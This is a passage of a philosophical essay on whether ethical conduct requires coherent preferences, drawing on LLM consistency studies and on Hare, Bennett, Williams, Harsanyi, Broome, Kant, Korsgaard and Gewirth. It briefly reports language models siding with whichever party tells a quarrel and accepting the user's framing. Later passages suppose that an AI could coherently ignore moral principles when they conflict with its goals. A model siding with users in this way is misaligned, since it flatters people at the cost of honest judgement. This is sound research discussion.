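A model's choices between options with uncertain results may be a better guide to its later behavior than the preferences it states. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from such choices describe that behavior much better.

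Trhlik and colleagues published their results in June 2026, as did Zhou and Ackerman, and developers have released stronger models since. The trend in *Utility Engineering* suggests that the newer models will rank outcomes even more consistently. It doesn't show whether the rankings will have more influence on what the models do, and in the tests by Trhlik and colleagues, context affected the most capable model most.

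### Moral verdicts

Moral judgement is harder to test because researchers usually can't check the answers against an agreed truth, but they can check whether a model gives the same verdict when nothing morally relevant has changed. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They had an LLM alter the posts without changing the underlying conflict, then collected 129,156 verdicts on the altered versions from four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

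Trivial edits to a post, such as changing the weather it described, altered 7.5% of the models' verdicts. That is roughly what we should expect from chance, because the models gave different verdicts on the same unedited post in 4% to 13% of cases. Changing the point of view, for example from "I" to "the main person", altered 24.3% of verdicts.

A good judge might not ignore the point of view. People who describe their own quarrels tend to leave things out, so it may make sense to trust a first-person account less than a neutral one. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered posts and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict, but a narrator can be less reliable even when the conflict is the same.

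The way the researchers asked for a verdict is harder to defend as morally relevant. They compared three methods: asking for the verdict first, asking for the explanation first, and giving the story alone with no instructions. In a sample of 1,200 posts, the verdicts from the two methods with instructions matched for only 67.6% of posts, and the verdicts from all three matched for 35.7%.

These figures probably exaggerate how often everyday verdicts would change. The sample had equal numbers of each verdict, including "no one at fault", where verdicts changed most easily. When a model received no instructions, another model had to turn its advice into a verdict, and even human readers often disagreed about how to do that. Still, it is hard to see why blame should depend on whether the model explains itself before or after giving its verdict.

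Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as slight as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the morals of LLMs could not be relied on.

All these tests measure whether a model answers different versions of a question consistently, but not whether its moral principles fit together. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, came closer by testing whether models contradict themselves within one moral theory. They used deontology, which judges an act by moral rules; utilitarianism, which judges it by its effect on overall happiness; and virtue ethics, which judges it by the character it expresses. For each theory, they asked three related questions about the same scenario, translated the answers into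 formal logic and looked for contradictions.

The rate of contradiction ranged from almost zero to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario. But the three models were small (7 to 20 billion parameters), and the questions stressed slightly different moral tensions. Different answers may be reasonable if one question emphasises a promise and another the harm in keeping it, but flatly contradictory answers are not.

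Developers could train models to be more consistent, but this might not improve their moral judgement. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that learned to give the same verdict when the order of the material changed. The researchers also gave it each person's account of the same quarrel. The model sided with whoever was speaking in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% after. The share of cases in which it accepted the user's framing of the problem rose from 5.2% to 7.5%.

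Adding four carefully chosen examples to the original model's instructions made it about as consistent as training did, and was better than training at reducing the rate at which it sided with both speakers, which fell to 26.8%. But with the examples, the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases, and it classified 32 of 587 fairly clear moral cases as impossible to resolve, compared with 5 before.

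## Does ethical conduct require coherence?

Not every good act requires coherence, since someone with badly confused moral beliefs can still do the right thing once. Acting rightly time after time and defending one's conduct to other people both take more consistency. But an ethical agent's preferences don't need to satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and some of the best reasons for violating them are moral.

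The claim that ethical conduct requires coherence can mean three things:

1. An agent needs coherence to act rightly on a single occasion.
2. An agent needs coherence to act rightly reliably, including in situations it hasn't met before.
3. An agent needs coherence to be answerable for its reasons, which means that it can say why it acted and accept what the same reason implies in other cases.

A driver who happens to stop at a crossing to answer his phone lets a pedestrian cross safely. He has done what he ought to do, but she can't count on him to stop tomorrow, and he can't give her safety as his reason for stopping.

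### Like cases and conflicting rules

Suppose a magistrate fines one driver £100 and another £500 for the same speed on the same road. If nothing else distinguishes the drivers, at least one of them has a fair complaint. The magistrate could justify the difference by citing an earlier conviction, but not her own bad mood. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found a similar fault in the language models they tested, whose verdicts often depended on whether the explanation came before or after the verdict.

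The philosopher R. M. Hare made this requirement, which he called *universalisability*, central to his theory of moral language. Anyone who makes a moral judgement about one case must make the same judgement about every case with the same general features. Names and pronouns don't count as general features, so the fact that a case involves oneself is never a relevant difference.

Hare's best-known example, from *Freedom and Reason* (1963), involves three people. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors send their debtors to prison. B would like to say that he ought to have A locked up. But the two debts are alike, so he must then agree that C ought to have *him* locked up, which he doesn't want. He can take back his judgement about A, or he can accept prison for himself. Both choices are consistent, although most of us would choose the first to avoid prison.

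Another argument for coherence is that nobody can follow rules that conflict. A nurse who must always tell patients the full truth and never upset them will break one rule when the truth is upsetting. If she has no way to decide between them, her conduct will depend on which rule she happens to remember.

A moral theory can avoid this by deriving everything from a single first principle. *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* (2014) explains that every part of such a theory either justifies another part or is justified by one, and that the theory has an answer to every moral question. The answers may still be unsatisfactory, for example if the principle is "Always do what the king wants."

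### Huckleberry Finn and Heinrich Himmler

The standard example of a good act without coherence comes from Mark Twain's *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a white boy from the slave state of Missouri, is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who is running away from his owner. Huck believes that helping a slave escape is a kind of theft, and he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Two slave hunters stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth but can't. He says "He's white," and afterwards feels wicked and weak.

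Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, points out that Huck's conscience gives him reasons to hand Jim over, based on property and what he owes Jim's owner, while he has only a feeling against it. He never thinks that slavery might be wrong. He does the right thing because he follows his feelings when they conflict with his principles. If he had acted consistently on what he believed, he would have handed Jim over.

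Bennett compares Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps and also felt a conflict between sympathy and principle. Himmler told his generals that it was hard to stand among hundreds of corpses and remain "decent", and he praised them for managing it. He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to a division in his mind. But he acted on his principles rather than his sympathy. The more faithfully he followed them, the more people he murdered, and he would have been a less terrible man if his will had been weaker.

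Bennett's third case is Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian who taught that sinners deserve eternal torment and that the saints in heaven will rejoice at the sight of it. Bennett considers this morality even worse than Himmler's, and he finds little sign that it troubled Edwards. Edwards's outlook seems to have had the least internal conflict of the three.

Bennett still thinks people should have principles. Huck gives them up, deciding to do whatever is handiest from then on, and Bennett thinks this is a mistake. Principles can guide people when anger or depression leaves them with little feeling for anyone else. Sympathy can also lead people to do the wrong thing, as when a mother can't bear to let a doctor examine her screaming child.

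Bennett advises checking principles against sympathies and revising any principle that leads to something unbearable. The poet Wilfred Owen went into the First World War an enthusiastic soldier and came close to pacifism after seeing what it did to people. Bennett doesn't always side with sympathy, though, and thinks the Allies were right to fight the Second World War despite its horrors. He describes a form of coherence reasoning in which feelings are among the things that have to fit together.

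### How sympathy fails

Huck's sympathy is less dependable than Bennett suggests. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, points to the end of the novel, where Jim is a prisoner in a cabin. Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could easily free him, but they spend three weeks acting out an adventure story instead. Huck shows no concern when they fill the cabin with rats and snakes, or when Jim damages his teeth on a piece of brass they hid in his food.

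Huck's sympathies are uneven even in the scene Bennett admires. When Jim says he may have to steal his own children out of slavery, Huck feels sorry for their owner, a man he has never met, rather than the children. Clarke concludes that Huck's moral beliefs shape his feelings, so the feelings can't reliably correct the beliefs. A novel can't show how often this happens in real life, but Clarke notes that Paul Bloom, Jesse Prinz and other writers on moral psychology also think empathy is prone to prejudice.

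Huck does eventually make his beliefs more coherent. He has learned from his society that black people feel less for their families than white people do, and then he hears Jim grieving for his wife and children. Later Jim gives up a good chance of escape to stay with Tom, who has a bullet in his leg. Huck explains this by deciding that Jim must be "white inside". On Clarke's reading, this lets Huck justify freeing Jim while still believing that slavery is acceptable for other black people. He could have removed the contradiction by giving up his belief in black inferiority, but he made Jim an exception instead.

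Clarke concludes from the book that people need conscious moral deliberation to overcome bad assumptions. Huck's case supports this only in part, because he arrived at "white inside" by thinking about a contradiction, and he used that thinking to protect his worst beliefs when he could have corrected them.

### Whether Huck deserves credit

A person can do the right thing without deserving praise for it. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly argues that people deserve praise when they do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Kant's prudent grocer charges fair prices because honesty is good for business, so he gets no moral credit for it.

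On Arpaly's reading, Huck does deserve credit. While travelling with Jim, he keeps noticing things that show Jim is a person like himself, though he never thinks them through. He even apologises to Jim, which his society would have found unthinkable. When he has the chance to betray Jim, he can't, because he has come to see him as a person. That is a good moral reason, whether or not Huck recognises it as one. Arpaly calls this *inverse akrasia*, which means doing the right thing against one's own best judgement.

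Her opposite case is an extremist called Ron, who would like to kill a woman called Tamara. Ron believes that killing is wrong only when the victim is Jewish, as Tamara is, and he spares her because he wants to do what is right. His belief, motive and action are coherent, but he deserves no praise for sparing her, since her ethnicity isn't what makes it wrong to kill her.

Arpaly's verdict on Huck depends on what motivated him. Clarke suggests that Huck may have felt only that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than other slaves. That would explain Huck's lie to the slave hunters equally well, but on Arpaly's account it wouldn't earn him praise. Sliwa (2016) sets a stricter condition in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, requiring the agent to know that the act is right and to be moved by its rightness. Huck can't meet it because he is sure he is doing wrong.

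Praise might depend on a different kind of coherence. Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) argue in *Praise, blame and the whole self* that praise depends on how well the motive for an act fits the rest of the person's character. A motive counts for more if it is deeply held and doesn't conflict with other deeply held beliefs and desires. Huck's concern for Jim could meet this standard if it is more deeply held than his racism, even though it contradicts principles he would confidently state.

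But suppose Jim's owner asked Huck why he had lied. Huck couldn't say that Jim had a right to be free, because he doesn't believe it. He could say only that he couldn't help himself, which wouldn't tell anyone how he would treat the next runaway. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* describes a family of theories on which people are morally responsible for conduct that reveals their true values, whether or not they endorse those values. Huck may well be responsible in that sense without being answerable for his reasons.

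### When duties conflict

An agent with good principles can still find that two of them require incompatible acts. In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), the philosopher Bernard Williams asked whether such conflicts must be a sign of error. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the Greek commander who has to sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail to Troy. Five claims about him can each seem reasonable:

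1. Agamemnon ought to spare his daughter.
2. Agamemnon ought to lead the expedition.
3. He can't do both.
4. If he ought to do each of two things, he ought to do both.
5. If he ought to do something, he can do it.

The first, second and fourth claims imply that Agamemnon ought to do both. The fifth then implies that he can, which contradicts the third. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, philosophers as different as Kant, Mill and Ross assumed that an adequate moral theory would have no real dilemmas. They would say that one of Agamemnon's duties defeats the other. Fives (2024) explains that, on this view, the conflict was only apparent and the defeated duty no longer binds him.

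Williams kept both duties and rejected the fourth claim, known as the *agglomeration principle*. He thought that conflicts between duties are more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. If someone believes that a train leaves at nine and that it leaves at ten, at least one belief is false, and they have no reason to regret dropping it. If Agamemnon decides to sail, that doesn't show his duty to his daughter was a mistake, and he would be right to feel that he had wronged her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams* describes his later view that rationality requires us to see conflicts of belief as ones we can eventually eliminate, but doesn't require this of ethical conflicts.

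Rejecting agglomeration completely seems excessive, because someone who ought to feed the cat and ought to lock the door surely ought to do both. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, therefore proposes that two duties combine only if the agent can fulfil them together.

Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that moral dilemmas don't show that a moral code is inconsistent. She defined a set of rules as consistent if, in some possible world, people can obey all of them in every situation that arises. McConnell (1988) illustrates this in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts* with a teacher who has promised to meet a student and comes across an accident on the way. The teacher can't both keep the promise and help the victim, but the rules to keep promises and help accident victims would never conflict in a world without accidents. Marcus also argued that we ought to arrange our lives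 and institutions so that such conflicts happen less often.

Marcus's test for consistency is easy to pass. "Never frighten a stranger" and "frighten every stranger you meet" are consistent by her definition, because everyone obeys both in a world where strangers never meet. McConnell notes that it is no comfort to someone in a dilemma to learn that her rules are consistent. A defence lawyer who has to keep her client's secrets and also tell the court about his perjury needs to know what to do in this world. McConnell distinguishes consistency from the ability to pick out one action, which the lawyer's rules lack.

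Some apparent dilemmas may not involve any wrongdoing. Greenspan (1983) reports Marcus's example of a doctor who can save only one of two patients who need her equally. Marcus holds that the doctor ought to save each of them. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) replies that someone choosing between equally needy people does nothing wrong by helping only one, provided that neither has a particular claim on her help. The choice may damage her for life, and she may feel that she owes somebody an apology, even though she has done nothing wrong. This reply works less well for Agamemnon, whose daughter has a particular claim on him.

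People following the same coherent moral theory can come into conflict, even if it requires one clear action of each person. McConnell imagines two parents, Sally and Frank, who have each promised their own daughter the same kind of doll for her birthday. The only shop that sells it has one left, and neither parent knows about the other. Under utilitarianism, each should buy the doll, given what they can foresee, but only one of them can.

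### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi used the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms in 1955 to argue for a version of utilitarianism. Imagine an observer who ranks policies from a moral point of view, including policies with uncertain results. Harsanyi made three assumptions:

1. Each person's preferences satisfy the axioms.
2. The observer's preferences satisfy them too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer.

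He proved that the observer must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities:

$$W = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_nu_n$$

A small example shows where the adding comes from. Ann and Bob are both ill, and each has a utility of 1 with a dose of medicine and 0 without it. In one lottery, a coin decides which of them gets a single dose. In another, they both get a dose if the coin lands heads, and neither does if it lands tails. Each of them has an even chance of a dose in both lotteries and is therefore indifferent, so the observer must be indifferent too. If *W*(1, 0) is the observer's utility when only Ann gets a dose, and so on, this means that

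$$\tfrac{1}{2}W(1,0) + \tfrac{1}{2}W(0,1) = \tfrac{1}{2}W(1,1) + \tfrac{1}{2}W(0,0)$$

Setting *W*(0, 0) to zero gives *W*(1, 1) = *W*(1, 0) + *W*(0, 1), so the value of treating both people is the value of treating Ann plus the value of treating Bob.

The ethical content comes mostly from outside the axioms. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser satisfies them, but it breaks Harsanyi's third assumption, because it cares how many paperclips there are even when nobody else does. An observer who wanted everyone to suffer could satisfy all three assumptions by giving each person a negative weight. We can rule that out by requiring the observer to prefer whatever somebody prefers and nobody opposes. Even then, one person's weight could be a thousand times another's.

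Ordinary utilitarianism also needs equal weights and a way to compare one person's utility with another's. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem supplies neither, since we can double all the numbers in Ann's utility function without changing any of her preferences. Amartya Sen also objected that such a function represents what someone prefers and need not measure how well off they are.

Harsanyi's assumptions also exclude some reasonable moral views. His theorem requires indifference between the lottery with two doses or none and the lottery with one. But someone who cares about equality might prefer the first, because Ann and Bob always end up equal in it and never do in the second. Someone desperate to avoid leaving both untreated might prefer the second.

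### Tossing a coin for the medicine

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's assumption that the observer's preferences satisfy the axioms. Suppose Ann and Bob have equal claims to the only dose. Giving it to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Bob, but tossing a coin seems better than either because it gives both a chance.

An observer who maximises expected utility can't prefer the coin toss. If giving the dose to Ann and giving it to Bob each have a utility of 10, the coin toss has an expected utility of 10 too, the average of the two.

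The axiom at fault is independence. To see this, suppose that delivering the dose to Ann costs a pound less, so that the observer slightly prefers giving it to her. Independence says that this preference must survive if we mix each option with an even chance of giving the dose to Ann:

- Mixing "give it to Ann" with "give it to Ann" means that Ann gets it for certain.
- Mixing "give it to Bob" with "give it to Ann" is a coin toss.

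So the observer must prefer giving Ann the dose outright over tossing a coin. A hospital that valued fairness at more than a pound would violate the axiom.

Dropping completeness doesn't let an agent prefer the coin toss both to treating Ann and to treating Bob. An agent with a set of utility functions prefers the toss to treating Ann only if every function ranks treating Bob above treating Ann, and it prefers the toss to treating Bob only if every function ranks treating Ann above treating Bob, so it can't have both preferences.

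Diamond's observer also seems to face a practical problem. Once the coin has landed in Ann's favour, the observer must again choose between giving her the dose and tossing a coin, so it seems the observer should keep tossing for ever. A sensible doctor stops after one toss because Bob has already had his chance. She cares about how the decision was made as well as who gets the dose.

### Broome's reply and its price

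The philosopher John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), put the doctor's concern into the description of the outcomes. "Ann gets the dose after a fair toss" and "Ann gets the dose and Bob never had a chance" are different outcomes, and the second is worse because it includes unfairness. With some invented utilities, the choice looks like this:

| Option | If heads | If tails | Expected utility |
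|---|---|---|---|
| Give the dose to Ann | Ann gets it, Bob had no chance (8) | Ann gets it, Bob had no chance (8) | 8 |
| Give the dose to Bob | Bob gets it, Ann had no chance (8) | Bob gets it, Ann had no chance (8) | 8 |
| Toss the coin | Ann gets it fairly (10) | Bob gets it fairly (10) | 10 |

The coin toss is now the best option, and the observer doesn't break any axiom. She also has no reason to toss again, since a second toss wouldn't make the result any fairer.

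If we could add any detail we liked to the description of an outcome, though, no preference would violate independence, just as any behaviour can maximise *some* utility function. Broome therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. It is rational to care whether Bob had a chance, but presumably not whether the doctor tossed a penny or a ten-pence piece. With this restriction, the axioms rule out some preferences again, but we need to know what is worth caring about before we can test whether someone's preferences are coherent, so we can't use the test to show that fairness matters.

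Broome also recognised the technical problem that the axioms require the observer to rank every mixture of outcomes, even impossible ones. One example is an even chance of "Ann gets it, Bob had no chance" and "Bob gets it, Ann had no chance". That lottery would give both Ann and Bob a chance, so neither outcome could be as described.

To keep Harsanyi's theorem, Broome has to count unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it, so that it lowers Bob's utility. This is plausible if Bob finds out and resents the unfairness, but less obvious if he never learns that there was any medicine.

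### Goods that nobody can rank

Completeness is also hard to defend as a requirement of ethics. Suppose a charity trustee can either pay for a hospice nurse or save a village library. She doesn't think either is better, and an extra £100 for the library wouldn't change her mind. She has a preferential gap between two good causes, and it seems harsh to call this a moral failing.

In some cases a wiser, better-informed trustee might know how many library books are worth one nurse, but there might be no such number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, so there isn't always an existing preference to discover. The trustees might agree on a points system for this year's grants because they have to decide somehow. That would put the two goods on one scale for this purpose, but it wouldn't mean the trustees had discovered a scale that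 already existed.

The gap in the trustee's ranking could lead them to give up the nurse for the library and then the library for a worse nurse, which would let the patients down for no benefit. Thornley's policy would prevent this without requiring a complete ranking.

### Absolute prohibitions

Some people believe that certain acts are wrong no matter how much good they would do. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes training AI systems to have absolute prohibitions of this kind and works out how such prohibitions affect an agent's preferences.

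In the simplest model, an agent ranks acts by how well they respect its duties and uses the value of the results only to break ties. If it has a duty not to kill, no number of cured headaches can justify a killing. This ranking violates continuity. It also rules out ordinary activities such as driving to the supermarket, because every drive carries some risk of killing someone.

Barrington's solution is to round expected weights. Suppose each killing has a weight of −1 and the agent rounds to the nearest tenth. A 1% risk of killing one person has an expected weight of −0.01, which rounds to zero, so the agent may take the risk if the benefits are large enough. A 20% risk of killing one person has an expected weight of −0.2, and a 1% risk of killing 100 people has an expected weight of −1, so no benefit can outweigh either risk if a safe option is available. An agent that ignored small probabilities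 instead would treat a 1% risk to one person and a 1% risk to a billion people alike, which Barrington thinks is a serious mistake.

Rounding solves the problem of driving but violates the *sure-thing principle*, which is closely related to independence. This principle says that if you ought to do something given that a claim is true, and also given that it is false, then you ought to do it. In Barrington's example, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber. It has 100 chambers and one bullet. If the bullet is in the first chamber, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will lead to, say, 1,000 other deaths. If the bullet is anywhere else, pulling the trigger will only frighten her.

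| What Ronnie knows | If he pulls the trigger | If he doesn't | What he ought to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first chamber is loaded | He kills Amber, which his duty forbids | 1,000 people die | Not pull |
| The first chamber is empty | He frightens Amber for no reason | Nothing happens | Not pull |
| There is a 1% chance that it is loaded | The risk rounds to zero, and 0.01 people die on average | 10 people die on average | Pull |

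Ronnie ought not to pull the trigger if the chamber is loaded, or if it is empty, but he ought to pull it while he doesn't know which. Barrington finds this plausible because a 1% risk is too small for the duty to apply, while the lives at stake still count.

Barrington argues that an agent like this need not lose out by its own standards, because loss in money-pump arguments depends only on the value of outcomes, while an absolutist also judges acts by duties. For example, an absolutist who refuses to kill one person to save five has got what she wanted most.

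This reply is convincing for someone who keeps a duty knowing what will be lost, but less so for Ronnie. Suppose he could open the revolver and look. Whatever he saw, he would not pull the trigger, and by his current estimate that would mean a loss of about ten lives on average. He therefore has a reason not to look, but most of us would think badly of a man who preferred not to know whether his gun was loaded.

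An absolutist also has to keep track of risks over time. Twenty separate 1% risks of killing someone add up to about an 18% chance of at least one death, even if the agent rounds each one down to zero. Barrington suggests that the agent should round more finely as it takes more risks, so that it can't carry out a forbidden act by splitting it into small risks. An absolutist therefore needs some coherence over time, even though its preferences don't satisfy the axioms.

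Grace expected pressures to make AI systems more coherent, and these could in principle weaken an absolute prohibition. Barrington argues that whether they do depends on what developers reward. For example, a medical AI might prescribe a headache pill that has a 50% chance of killing the patient. If training penalises the prescription even when the patient survives, the system never gains by ignoring the prohibition and has no incentive to learn to maximise expected value.

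### The coherence that ethics needs

Ethical agents can have good reasons to violate completeness or continuity. They can also have good reasons to violate independence, unless we describe outcomes as Broome does. None of these cases gives a moral reason for circular preferences. A doctor who ranked Ann above Bob, Bob above Carol and Carol above Ann would have to explain to each patient why another ranked higher.

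Reliable conduct does need a kind of consistency between attempts. If two situations are alike in every morally relevant way, and only one act is right in them, an agent that acts differently in each must act wrongly in at least one. The trustee can still fund a nurse this year and a library next year, because both choices are acceptable. An agent may also need to treat two people differently when their situations look alike but differ in something important. Measuring this kind of consistency therefore requires first deciding which differences matter.

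Coherence reasoning is most useful when circumstances change. An agent with good habits might never need it if its circumstances stay much the same. But rules that have always worked together can conflict in a new situation, and sympathy for friends may not extend to strangers. An agent that can't revise its principles and feelings in light of each other will probably do wrong eventually, though it's also possible to revise the wrong thing, as Huck does when he decides that Jim is "white inside."

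The claim about answerability holds up best. If a doctor says she treated Ann because Ann needed it, and then refuses to treat Bob, who needs it just as much, she has three honest options. She can point to a relevant difference, change her mind about one of the patients, or admit that need wasn't her reason. She doesn't have to resolve every conflict between her duties before she can answer for what she does. Agamemnon could explain why he sacrificed his daughter so that his fleet could sail, and still say he had wronged her.

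Being answerable in this sense doesn't make anyone good, however. Himmler could explain his policies, and he accepted what his principles implied.

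## Can a coherent agent be immoral?

Immanuel Kant thought people who act immorally are always inconsistent in some way, and in the twentieth century Christine Korsgaard and Alan Gewirth each tried to prove something similar. If any of them was right, Himmler's principles only seemed to fit together, and coherence is enough for ethical conduct. But each argument has a step from what an agent wants for itself to what it owes other people, and an agent seems able to reject that step without contradicting itself. So a coherent agent can probably be immoral, although philosophers still disagree.

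### Kant and the false promise

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a man who needs money and knows he won't be able to pay it back. Nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay. Kant's argument that he mustn't make the promise goes roughly like this:

1. The man's policy (his *maxim*, in Kant's terms) is to borrow money on a false promise whenever he needs it.
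2. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe a promise to repay, so nobody would lend money because of one.
3. The man therefore can't consistently want his false promise to work and also want everyone to follow his policy.
4. People may act only on policies that they could want everyone to follow. *(disputed step)*
5. So he may not make the promise.

The man doesn't contradict himself, because he doesn't want both things. He wants other people to keep their promises so that lenders will go on trusting borrowers like him. A forger similarly needs most banknotes to be genuine.

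Kant wrote that when we break a duty, we don't want our policy to become a universal law, but only want an exception for ourselves. Wanting that exception is inconsistent for someone who believes that everyone ought to keep promises, or who claims a moral right to lie that he denies to others. A liar who makes no moral claims avoids the inconsistency.

*Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) translates Kant's test into a language that a computer can reason with. A program that searches for counterexamples showed that the test doesn't follow from the underlying logic of obligation, so the paper adds it as an axiom. The addition doesn't create a contradiction. We would expect both results if the test makes a substantial claim about how to live, though a Kantian could reply that the underlying logic leaves out what it is to will something.

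The result of the test also depends on how we describe the policy. Suppose someone shops just before closing time because the shop is quiet then. If everyone did that, the shop would be packed, but she isn't doing anything wrong. A Kantian could say that her real policy is to shop whenever it's quiet, which everyone could follow. But then the borrower could say that his real policy is to lie only while lies are rare enough for people to believe them. If everyone followed that policy, lenders could still trust most promises and his lie could work. We need to know which description is right, and we can't work that out from consistency alone.

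### Korsgaard on valuing humanity

Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) begins with our ability to step back from our desires. Someone who wants revenge can ask whether wanting it is any reason to take it. Her argument is long, but the main steps are these:

1. When I reflect on a desire, I can't act on it unless I treat it as a reason.
2. What I treat as a reason depends on how I see myself, for example as a parent, a nurse or a citizen.
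3. I could give up any one of these identities, but I need some identity or other, because without one I would have no reasons to act at all.
4. I need one because I am a reflective being, which is roughly what Korsgaard means by my *humanity*. So whenever I treat something as a reason, I must value my own humanity.
5. If I must value my own humanity, I must value everyone's. *(disputed step)*
6. So I may not treat other people as mere tools for my own ends.

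Suppose a nurse gets up at five because her patients need her. If she asks why she should care about being a nurse, she may say it gives her life purpose. Korsgaard thinks this answer commits the nurse to valuing herself as someone who needs purposes.

That can be questioned too. I need oxygen to enjoy music, but that need doesn't make the music good, and I don't have to value my lungs for their own sake. Even if the nurse does value her humanity, she might value it because it is hers. Parents often love their children this way, and they aren't being inconsistent if they don't love other people's children the same way.

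Korsgaard answers that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are. She draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there couldn't be a language only one person could understand. When a student and a teacher look for a time to meet, each treats the other's timetable as something they both have to take into account. If a victim asks her tormentor how he would like it if someone did the same to him, Korsgaard thinks that he can't hear her words as mere noise, and that if he understands them, he has to acknowledge a reason to stop.

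People can understand a reason without sharing it. A kidnapper's plan works only because he understands why the parents want their child back. He takes their reasons into account when he sets the ransom, but those reasons don't move him to release the child. Korsgaard would say that he hasn't thought it through, but his understanding of the parents doesn't show that he hasn't.

### Gewirth's proof

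Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978) starts from even less. He tries to show that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept the *Principle of Generic Consistency*, which tells agents to respect other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as their own. Here is a shortened version of the argument:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
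4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them, which means that other people ought not to interfere with them. *(disputed step)*
6. The same argument applies to every agent, so every agent has this right.

The argument applies even if I am unkind or my purpose is bad. It applies to a burglar, for example, because he needs to be free and reasonably healthy to burgle houses.

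Needing something is different from having a right to it. Suppose two hikers are lost in the desert and find a bottle with enough water for only one of them. Each needs the water to stay alive and so wants the other to leave it alone. If needing the water gave each of them a right to it, each would have a duty to leave it for the other, and neither would be allowed to drink it.

Gewirth argues that an agent who denies having a right to freedom must accept that other people may interfere with its freedom, which contradicts its belief that it must be free. But a goalkeeper who must stop the ball doesn't think the striker has a duty not to shoot. Similarly, an agent can do everything it can to stop others from interfering while believing that they have no duty to leave it alone.

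### What the computer checked

In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) checked a version of this proof with Isabelle, a program that verifies each step. An ordinary laptop can verify the whole argument in under a second.

To make it work, they had to add premises that Gewirth hadn't stated. Their earlier and fuller version, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth’s Proof*, shows where these come in. The part from "I need it" to "others must not interfere" goes like this in ordinary language:

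1. My freedom and well-being are necessarily good for me.
2. If an agent regards something as necessarily good, and it is possible, then it ought to happen. *(added)*
3. So I ought to have freedom and well-being.
4. If something ought to happen, it ought to be possible. *(added)*
5. It is possible for me to have freedom and well-being only if nobody interferes with them. *(added)*
6. So it ought to be the case that nobody interferes, which is what it means for me to have a right.

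The argument depends mostly on the premise that turns "good for me" into "ought to happen". Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe it as an instrumental obligation and say it was the weakest premise they could find. It applies only to things an agent regards as good almost by definition, so it doesn't imply that I ought to have an ice cream whenever I want one.

But an instrumental "ought" normally applies to a particular person because of that person's purposes. A burglar who doesn't want to leave fingerprints ought to wear gloves, but the householder has no duty to lend him a pair. The formal language doesn't record whose "ought" it is, so a claim about what I ought to secure for my own purposes can turn into a claim about what other people ought to let me have. If we kept track of this, the conclusion would be only that interference is bad for my purposes, and my enemies could agree with that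 and still interfere.

The step from one agent to all agents seems safer. The 2018 proof concludes that each agent has the right from its own perspective, which might allow me to recognise only mine. The 2019 version proves that every agent has the right from every perspective, without adding a moral principle at this step, as Gewirth had claimed was possible. This doesn't support the earlier step, though, because the proof generalises a right that the agent may not have had.

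A computer can show that a conclusion follows from some premises, but not that the premises are true. It can also show that "trout can sing" follows from "all fish can sing" and "trout are fish." Fuenmayor and Benzmüller confirmed that their premises don't contradict each other, but neither do the premises about trout. They say their aim wasn't to defend Gewirth's theory.

*Safety without alignment* (2023) argues that if we accept Gewirth's argument, his principle binds any artificial general intelligence as well as any human. The AI might still not obey it. No physical agent can find and remove every contradiction in its beliefs, so an AI might deny the principle without noticing that it was contradicting itself. It might also notice the contradiction and keep denying the principle, if the contradiction didn't interfere with its goals.

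### The coherent Caligula

In 1999 the philosopher Allan Gibbard replied to Korsgaard by describing an imaginary agent, Caligula, who consistently aims to maximise suffering. Petersen cites this case as a reason to doubt that coherence is enough for ethics.

This Caligula can have coherent preferences. If he always prefers the outcome with more total suffering, and the gamble with more expected suffering, he satisfies all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. His beliefs can obey the laws of probability, and his goal never has to change. He makes no exception for himself, because he would accept his own torture if it increased the total.

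Kant's test doesn't obviously rule out Caligula's policy. False promises stop working if everyone makes them, but Caligula would be delighted if everyone tried to cause as much suffering as possible. Kant also required that we be able to *want* a world in which everyone follows our policy. He argued that nobody could want a world where people don't help each other, because everyone sometimes needs help. Caligula might need help too, but he could accept going without it if that caused more suffering overall.

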